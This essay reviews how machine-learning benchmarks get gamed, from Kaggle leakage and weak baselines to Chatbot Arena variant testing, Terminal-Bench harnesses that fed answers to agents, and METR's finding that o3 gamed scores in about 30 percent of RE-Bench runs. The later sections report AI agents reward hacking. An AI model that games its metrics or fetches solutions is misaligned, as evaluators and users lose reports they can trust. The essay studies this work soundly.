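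The winner, Gabor Melis, credited his advantage to careful nested cross-validation, which tests each choice on training data that wasn't used to make it. His scores on the public data varied much less from one setting to the next. Nested cross-validation was good scientific practice and also the best way to win. The organisers later released all 818,238 collisions, leaving none for an independent check. Some later studies have reported scores well above Melis's 3.81, and in their review, the organisers consider overfitting the most likely reason. One thorough reanalysis with newer software also reached 3.81.

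Small test sets are more vulnerable to reuse. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve abstract visual puzzles, raised a concern that entrants had received some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If a program can solve 30 percent of such tasks, its score on 100 of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of 10,000 equally good programs would score about 18 points too high if their mistakes were independent, and about 11 points too high if their mistakes were as correlated as those of the ImageNet models. Real entries differ in quality, so this calculation shows the size of the risk, not how much anyone gained. An entrant could also submit a program that handles only one type of puzzle and use its score to estimate roughly how many hidden tasks are of that type.

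Bönisch and Losaria (2025) also found in *Kaggle Chronicles* that Kaggle entrants' models generalise well on average, but the same community has shown little restraint when there was an easier way to score well. Sculley and colleagues report that teams will exploit anything that improves their position on the leaderboard, knowingly or not. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, and competitors found they could read the answers from the timestamps. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data, including a graph, and used it to their advantage. Overfitting a large test set through its leaderboard takes thousands of submissions and wins nothing if a private set decides the prize, whereas the timestamps revealed the answers at once, including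 those for the private data.

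## Weak baselines and leaked data in published machine learning

In a Kaggle contest, every team tries to make its own entry as good as possible, and the organisers score them all. In most research papers, one team runs both its new method and the older methods it hopes to beat, called baselines. That team has little reason to work as hard on the baselines as on its own method. The comparison can then be unfair even if each model would do about as well on new data as it did on the test. Other papers report scores that are too high because the researchers separated their training and test data badly, and a new test set made in the same way would have the same flaw.

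### How unequal tuning produces a gain

Tuning is the search for good training settings, such as how fast a model learns and how strongly training discourages memorisation. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies with its settings around an average of 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method and keeps the best will reach about 82.2 percent. If the researcher runs the old method once, with settings that somebody else chose for another dataset, it will score about 80 percent. The new method will appear about 2.2 points better only because it was tuned more.

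A gain that comes from tuning the new method harder than the old one mostly survives on new data, because good settings do make a better model. Anyone who reruns the comparison with the published settings will get the same result, and the error appears only when somebody tunes the old method just as hard. The ImageNet replication could not have detected this error because it tested models largely as their developers had built them.

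### Old methods with equal tuning

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned three designs for programs that predict the next word of a text. One was the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that was the usual baseline. The other two were newer and had beaten it in published results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of words the program is still choosing between, so lower is better. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same automatic tuner to run thousands of trials.

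| Design | Published perplexity at a similar size | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network designed by automated search (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design, the LSTM, went from last to first. It improved by 10.7 points, and Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1 point is too large to be chance. The highway network improved by only 3.2 points, probably because its developers had already tuned it well, which Melis and colleagues call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured the LSTM. They had also given all three designs up-to-date training techniques, so settings alone don't explain the whole improvement.

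Results on a second collection of text, WikiText-2, show how much settings matter. An LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, which is how earlier researchers had produced their results, and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2 itself. That difference is larger than any between the three tuned designs.

Progress on the Penn Treebank was nonetheless real. A large LSTM had scored 78.4 in 2014, twenty points worse than the retuned one. Researchers mistakenly credited new designs with gains that came largely from better training, which is compatible with the finding that ImageNet gains carried over to new photographs.

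In research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, the progress itself was doubtful. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers that proposed neural-network recommenders at four leading conference series. They asked the papers' authors for any missing code or data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce seven of the papers. They ran those seven recommenders with the settings the original authors had reported as best. For comparison, they added simple methods, such as suggesting items similar to those a user already liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method.

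Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. One test checked whether a program's top five suggestions included an item the user had chosen. On the Epinions dataset, a neural method from 2018 succeeded for 42 percent of users, while suggesting the five most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54 percent. The original paper on the neural method did not include this comparison.

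Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Several later teams used one of the seven methods, neural collaborative filtering, as the standard to beat. Yet simple methods did better on one of its two datasets, and a linear model did better on the other. A new neural method could therefore beat the standard and still be worse than a method from 2011. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress". A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Neither study could test the papers it failed to reproduce, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

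Copied numbers did similar damage in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, such as for image search. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on the same network, tuning each automatically for 50 rounds without using the test data. The table shows how often a network placed a test image nearest to another image of the same class.

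| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online (SOP) | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Thirteen years of work had improved results by at most 4 points. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose version of the old methods used only a tiny fraction of the image pairs available at each training step. Most later authors cited those numbers instead of running the old methods. Some also used a stronger network than their rivals. A widely cited 2017 paper used one that scored 48.7 percent on the bird photographs before any metric learning, compared with 41.1 percent for the network behind the competing results.

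Comparing methods under equal conditions can also be unfair. One of the 14 methods did poorly on the bird images when the network processed 32 at a time, as in the main comparison, but matched the others when the network processed 256 at a time.

### Choosing the datasets

Recommender-system researchers had no single prominent benchmark, so they could search for a dataset that made their results look good. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted more than 20 public datasets in the papers they examined, and most of the datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

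In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) calculated what this freedom allows. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its measured advantage varies from dataset to dataset by chance. An author who tests both on 20 datasets and reports only one has a 64 percent chance of finding a result that is significant at the 5 percent level. Requiring the author to report more datasets doesn't help. If the author reports the better half of the 20, the average advantage is about 0.77 standard deviations, and a test that treats those ten as a fair sample gives a p-value of about 0.008. Reporting the best 50 out of 100 gives a far smaller p-value. Komiyama and Maehara also compared two real methods on 66 datasets and could select datasets that made one look better, even though the other was better on most of the 66. Someone who then tested both methods on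 a random sample of other datasets could detect the selection.

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins, even when nobody chose them to favor a particular model. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared about 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets.

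### A catalogue of questionable practices

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and lists 41 experimental design choices that can lead to false conclusions. Many are innocent, such as the order of the training examples. The following are closer to gaming, and testing on new data would expose only some of them.

| Practice | What the researcher does | Would new data from the same source expose it? |
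|---|---|---|
| Selective tuning | Tunes a favoured method and neglects the baselines | No |
| Weak baselines | Compares the new method only with inferior ones | No |
| Unequal computing budgets | Spends far more computing on finding settings for one method | No |
| P-hacking | Chooses the data and the analysis after seeing which give a significant result | Usually |
| P-fishing | Looks for significant results beyond the original hypothesis | Usually |
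| HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) | Presents a result found by p-fishing as if it had been predicted | It may refute the result, but not reveal the false account of it |

### Leakage in published science

Scientists in many fields now use machine learning, and some let information about the test answers into training. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that together identified such errors in 294 publications. By May 2024, their running survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected publications in 30 fields.

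These totals don't give an error rate for all of science, because the survey includes only reviews that found problems. They are also an undercount, since most reviewers read the publications without checking the code. The share of papers with problems varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in law.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. In the most basic type, researchers have no separate test set. In others, they put tissue images from the same patient in both the training and the test data, or they give the model information it would not have in practice. For example, one team predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

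Their detailed case is civil war prediction. Several political scientists had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

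Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 suitable papers with complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models were superior. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Correcting the leakage eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 AUC to 0.01 in the fourth.

If the errors had fallen on four of the 12 papers at random, the chance of hitting exactly those four would have been 1 in 495. More likely, leakage produced the claims, because complex models pick up leaked information more easily than simple ones do. All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and nobody could have found the errors just by reading the text. Leakage can also go unnoticed in widely read papers. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer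 paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found its leakage.

### How much each flaw adds

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how different flaws affect AUC on 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct procedure, then the same procedure with one deliberate flaw, and compared the results. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows.

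| Flaw | Average inflation of AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or similar preparation of training and test data together | −0.007 to 0.001 |
| Using test scores to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds (random forests) | 0.016 |
| Ignoring time order, where conditions change over time (14 datasets) | 0.023 |
| Picking the best of ten models by test score | 0.040 |
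| Copying test rows into the training data | up to about 0.07 |

Textbooks commonly warn about the first flaw, but it made almost no difference. Copied rows did the most damage in models that can memorise single examples.

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so training the same method with another seed can give a slightly different model. If researchers report only the best seed, the reported score rises with the number of seeds they try. For random forests, which combine many decision trees built partly at random, the gain is 0.012 AUC for five seeds, 0.016 for ten and 0.026 for a hundred. For logistic regression the gain is zero, because every seed leads to the same model.

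Roth also reports a figure of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, from a separate experiment, and does not reconcile it with the mean of 0.016. The smaller figure fits better with Roth's measurement of ordinary variation between seeds. On the median dataset, random-forest scores had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds, so the best of ten would be only about 0.004 above the average. The mean is presumably higher than this because scores vary more on small datasets.

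The seed effect almost disappears on larger datasets. In tests at different sizes, it fell from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.059 at 2,000, 0.007 at 5,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. The size at which it disappears is less certain, because Roth used a different group of datasets for the two largest sizes, which may account for part of the drop after 2,000 rows. If the effect had shrunk from there in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, as Roth expects of chance variation, it would have been about 0.037 at 5,000.

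The gain from picking a model by its test score doesn't shrink in the same way, and was still 0.039 at 10,000 rows. Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90 percent of this gain at the median size but only about 10 percent at 10,000 rows. The rest is real improvement, because some of the ten models are better than others and the gain is measured against one picked at random.

These are average effects of flaws that Roth inserted on purpose, using tabular data and no neural networks. Roth also develops software meant to prevent such flaws. Mistakes in published work can have much larger effects. The civil-war paper lost 0.13 AUC, nearly twice the largest average in the table.

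### Error, custom or intent

Most of these cases look like mistakes or common practice. Researchers who wanted to hide a flaw would be unlikely to publish the code that reveals it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in the published code of two recommender papers that the researchers had used test results to decide how long to train. Musgrave and colleagues found a 2019 paper that omitted a trick worth 2 points, although its public code explained the trick. Narayanan writes on the survey's website that he has made such errors several times and will probably do so again.

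Ignorance of how much results vary between runs is also widespread. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs gave accuracies from 9 to 99 percent. They also cite a survey of 900 people in which 84 percent were unsure or unaware of variation caused by how an experiment is implemented. Someone who doesn't know that random seeds affect results can report a lucky run in good faith.

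SpectralCF's authors published their own division of a film-rating dataset into training and test data. On that division, SpectralCF, a recommender, scored 50 percent higher on one measure than the best simple method. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the recommender did slightly worse on the same measure than recommending the most popular films to everyone. The published test data contained far more ratings of popular films than a random division would produce. SpectralCF's authors did not explain this when asked, and a programming mistake could have caused it.

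Incentives can explain why unequal tuning so consistently favours the new method, even if nobody plans to deceive. Ignorance doesn't fully explain it, since uninformed researchers should sometimes overtune a baseline. Researchers keep working on a new method when it scores badly, but when the baseline scores badly they already have a publishable result. Copying an old baseline score from another paper saves time and also makes the gain look bigger. Psychologists who left out outcome measures were in a similar position, and most of them thought their conduct was defensible.

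Musgrave and colleagues describe tuning on test results as a breach of "one of the most basic commandments of machine learning", yet most metric-learning papers did not set aside separate data for choosing settings. Authors checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one, and reviewers accepted the papers. Within that subfield, what researchers expected of each other differed from the textbook rule. This counts against the claim that researchers mostly refrain from gaming, at least for its milder forms. It is little evidence of whether they would alter a scoring program or copy an answer file, which nobody could mistake for normal practice.

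Reformers have mostly responded by asking for more disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sheet of 21 questions on which researchers would have to explain why their results are free of leakage. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on *REFORMS*, a broader checklist from Princeton University. Leading machine-learning conferences have introduced their own checklists, and a journal on recommender systems now accepts registered reports.

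Researchers seem to respond to what reviewers check. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues observed that authors were sharing the code for their main method more often than before, probably because conferences had started to consider reproducibility when judging papers. But authors often still did not share the code for the baselines or for the tuning.

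## Language-model leaderboards from 2023 to 2026

Neglecting a baseline could help a researcher get published. From 2023 onwards, companies selling language models competed on public leaderboards, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that a good result helped them impress customers and investors. These companies usually kept their training data and failed experiments private, so outsiders had little to check.

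### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks are on the web with their answers, so a developer can accidentally train a language model on test questions. Developers commonly delete training passages that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but this misses reworded questions. Developers decide for themselves how carefully to search, and readers can't tell from a score whether contamination was due to accident, carelessness or fraud.

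*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with new questions, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. The original benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People working for Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, wrote a new set called GSM1k, with 1,205 problems of the same kind, without help from any language model.

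Two checks suggested that the old and new problem sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

The models whose scores fell most did about 8 percentage points worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on the old ones. Scores fell at almost every size of Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral, and for some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Even the models whose scores fell could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

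Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone. If the second explanation is right, the steady scores are weak evidence of the developers' restraint.

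Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One model's score dropped heavily although it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also inflate a score by collecting training questions that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it, neither of which requires training on test questions.

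Keeping new questions secret, as Scale AI did at first, means trusting whoever holds them. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. This conflict of interest matters less for arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong, than for tests in which hired experts judge which answer is better.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found much cruder traces in some recent models. It tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the official answers, although none of these had appeared in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with the official answer.

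| Test set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

Baidu's model even reproduced a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. Bad luck is a poor excuse for leakage on this scale, because other companies had access to the same web and mostly kept these questions out of their training data. But the recitations don't show whether anyone at Baidu added the test files on purpose.

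The researchers then rescored the models, counting every leaked question as wrong. Baidu's model fell from first to last of the four, with its average over 20 benchmarks dropping from 85.2 to 68.6. This overstates the leak's effect, since the model could have solved many of those questions anyway. The published figures imply that it answered about 92 percent of the leaked GSM8K questions correctly and about 86 percent of the rest. That gap is similar to the larger drops on GSM1k, though the remaining questions may also have been in the training data.

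*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that can work as an agent. The model mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. When the researchers instead prompted the model to list its instructions, it included hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. For a task on harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which a model could guess from a music textbook. It is harder to explain by guessing Schaeffer and Räuker's own finding that the model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

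A developer could cheat its way to first place on a leaderboard by training on only some of the benchmark's datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many the developer would have to train on. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 ranked models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 if it counted how often each model beat the others.

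### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed set of questions that could leak. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena, the organisation behind it, now calls itself Arena.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating skill from paired contests. Each language model i has a strength π_i, and the probability that it beats model j is

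P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A program finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. This lets the Arena compare models that have never been paired. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should be stronger than C. The Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

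The method relies on each model's recorded votes being a fair sample of its long-run votes. It also measures only what visitors prefer, and they may prefer a friendly tone as much as a correct answer.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed this was the released model, but soon noticed that the public version lacked the ranked one's expressive, emoji-filled answers. The Arena then tested the public version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

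According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that the ranked entry was a chat-optimised version and that it was trying out many versions. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated the models' scores.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the entry to please human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and said it was updating its policies.

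The statement refers to LMArena's expectations and cites no rule that Meta had broken. As heise online notes, nothing specifically prohibited customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". The label was accurate, like the first description of the Beatles experiment, but it didn't tell readers what they most needed to know, that they could not download the second-place model.

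### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Llama 4 entry was part of a wider practice. The researchers analysed data on two million Arena votes and found that some companies were testing many unreleased models under false names. The Arena published a score only for the version that a company released.

To count these private variants, the researchers sampled matches between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google. They also attributed 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images to Meta, bringing its total to 43. A model can be wrong about its maker, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

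Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few matches.

Publishing only the best of several results breaks the assumption of a fair sample, because the Bradley-Terry calculation treats that result as if it came from a single test. A score from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the best of several is usually too high, as with repeated ImageNet submissions.

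How much a company could gain this way is disputed:

| Evidence | What was compared | Difference in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as Singh and colleagues summarise it | Best of 10 variants against one | About 100 |
| Simulation, as they describe it in detail | Best of 20 variants against one | About 50 |
| Live test on the Arena | Two identical copies of one model | 17 (1069 and 1052) |
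| Live test on the Arena | Two versions of a larger model | 38 (1097 and 1059) |
| LMArena's own estimate | 50 tests, with 3,000 votes | About 11 |

The two simulated gains cannot both be right. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require only about 27. The gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

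In the live test, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. Their scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them. A gap of that size is unremarkable, because the error margins were about 21 points either way. But a company could exploit this luck by submitting many models and keeping the best score. Those margins correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

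Private testing also gives companies data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. This data could help a company prepare for future votes because some prompts recur; 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena data by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copy trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 65.9 percent compared with 66.5 percent.

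### The Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that the 100-point gain was an artefact of a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, that the two identical models' error margins overlapped, and that ArenaHard, which uses an AI model as the judge, is not the Arena. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any company could test as many variants as the Arena had room for and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January. LMArena's list of corrections did not dispute the count of 27.

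LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard deviation of about 6 points, if ties are ignored. The best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points by luck, close to LMArena's estimate of 11, and new votes after release would gradually remove the advantage.

If a company's variants really differ, choosing the one visitors like best gives it an advantage that new votes do not remove. LMArena considers this selection a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds only if visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality, which the Llama 4 entry gives reason to doubt. Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply did not address companies' freedom to test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

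LMArena said it had published rules in March 2024 on testing unreleased models. But it promised to state explicitly in future that every company may test several variants, so a company reading the earlier rules could have missed this. It also promised clearer records of retired models. If a company had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena would mark the published score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes.

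Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. A company that wants a ranking before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, as they did with Llama 4, Arena removes the entry.

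Singh and colleagues had asked for two stricter rules, a limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena, one of the field's most influential leaderboards, was offering this repeated private testing as a service by 2025. In 2015, by contrast, ImageNet's organisers asked Baidu to stay away for a year after it made at least 200 submissions.

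### Answers hidden in the harness

Terminal-Bench measures how well AI agents use typed commands to carry out tasks on a computer. Entrants supply their own harness, which can matter as much as the model. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found that switching harnesses while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A small company without its own model can therefore reach the top of the leaderboard by building a better harness.

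In 2026, outside auditors found that the harnesses of the top three entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard were passing answers to the model. The Terminal-Bench maintainers published a notice describing incidents involving three teams:

| Entry | What it did | The team's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1 (OpenBlock), on version 1.0 | Changed the time limits | It did not know this was cheating | The team resubmitted |
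| OB-1 (OpenBlock) | Stored encrypted solutions inside its program | It apologised publicly | The maintainers removed it |
| Pilot (QuantFlow) | Uploaded each task's test files while setting up its agent | It had copied over code from its own testing system by accident | The maintainers removed it and invited the team to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Downloaded solutions from the internet into a file of notes for its agent | None in the notice | The maintainers changed those scores to zero |

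QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, because developers routinely run tests while building software and could leave the files in place. Encrypted solutions are harder to explain as an accident, since people encrypt files mainly to keep others from reading them.

The auditors suspected that coding agents had written the offending harness code. A developer might have asked an agent to raise the score and submitted the result without reading it closely. In that case, the agent would have devised the trick, and the developer's fault would be poor supervision. The suspicion is unproven, and none of the explanations in the maintainers' notice mentions a coding agent.

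The new rules distinguish cheating from reward hacking. Cheating means the submitter alters the benchmark to give an agent an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. The maintainers remove such a submission immediately and decide case by case whether the team may return. Reward hacking means the model itself finds a loophole, most often by looking up a solution online, and the only penalty is losing the score for that attempt. Under this distinction, a submitter who supplies answers is responsible for them even if an agent wrote the code.

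Teams must now submit a full record of every successful attempt, and an AI judge searches these records for reward hacking. Teams can dispute the judge's findings. In late 2025, NIST had urged evaluators to adopt this kind of review.

### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The original SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as successful if it passes hidden tests, which were mostly written for the original human fix. In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to select 500 sound problems for SWE-bench Verified, and companies began quoting their results on it whenever they released a model.

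OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to stop using the benchmark, one of which was that many tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for.

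That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that failed only these would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Further gains would have come increasingly from knowing or guessing what the hidden tests required.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the problem did not mention, and roughly identified the later software version that had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official repairs, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

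OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

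Flawed tasks do not always distort a ranking. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by up to 12 points but the agents' ranking hardly changed. Contamination is more likely to change a ranking, because some models were trained on more of the answers than others.

### Broken rules and broken norms

| Conduct | Did it break a rule? | Did it break a norm of fair testing? |
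|---|---|---|
| Training on public code that contains SWE-bench repairs | No | No, if the developer looks for the problem and reports it |
| Releasing a base model that recites most of a test set | No | Yes, through neglect at least |
| Testing many private variants and publishing one score | No | Yes, if the company hides the number tested |
| Ranking a specially tuned Llama 4 beside a different public release | Not an explicit one | Yes |
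| Supplying solutions or test files through a Terminal-Bench harness | Yes, by the maintainers' judgement | Yes |

The verdict on private variants is the most debatable. Companies have good reasons to try several versions of a product and release the one people prefer, but publishing the winner's score without saying how many others they tried conflicts with fair testing. Simmons and colleagues wanted psychologists to stop making the same omission. However, several large companies tested variants this way and the Arena allowed it, so it may have been normal practice among them, as tuning on test results was in metric learning.

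Some restraint remained despite commercial pressure. None of these cases shows a leading laboratory deliberately giving its model the test answers, although secret training data would make that hard to discover. The companies freely used an advantage that the organisers allowed and outsiders could barely see. The teams known to have built answers into their harnesses were smaller, and they did so on a leaderboard where others could inspect their entries.

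ForgeCode fits the categories least well. Its developers' harness begins by writing notes for the agent, and in several attempts the agent filled those notes with solutions from the internet. The maintainers listed this under cheating but imposed the penalty for reward hacking. They may have been unsure whether the developers intended the downloads or the agent found the shortcut by itself.

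## How often research agents game their metrics

The Terminal-Bench maintainers could not always tell whether a shortcut came from a developer or an agent. Evaluators who run agents themselves can usually tell, because they write the tasks, record every step and know that no person helped.

### METR's counts from 2025

The first broad record of research agents gaming their metrics was METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025. It covers HCAST, a set of software tasks, many of them scored as pass or fail, and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research problems. METR's most complete figures are for OpenAI's o3 model.

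METR found that o3 gamed the score in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs and about 30 percent of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task. METR thinks the main reason for the difference may be that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to exploit and may also have led it to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with a different harness.

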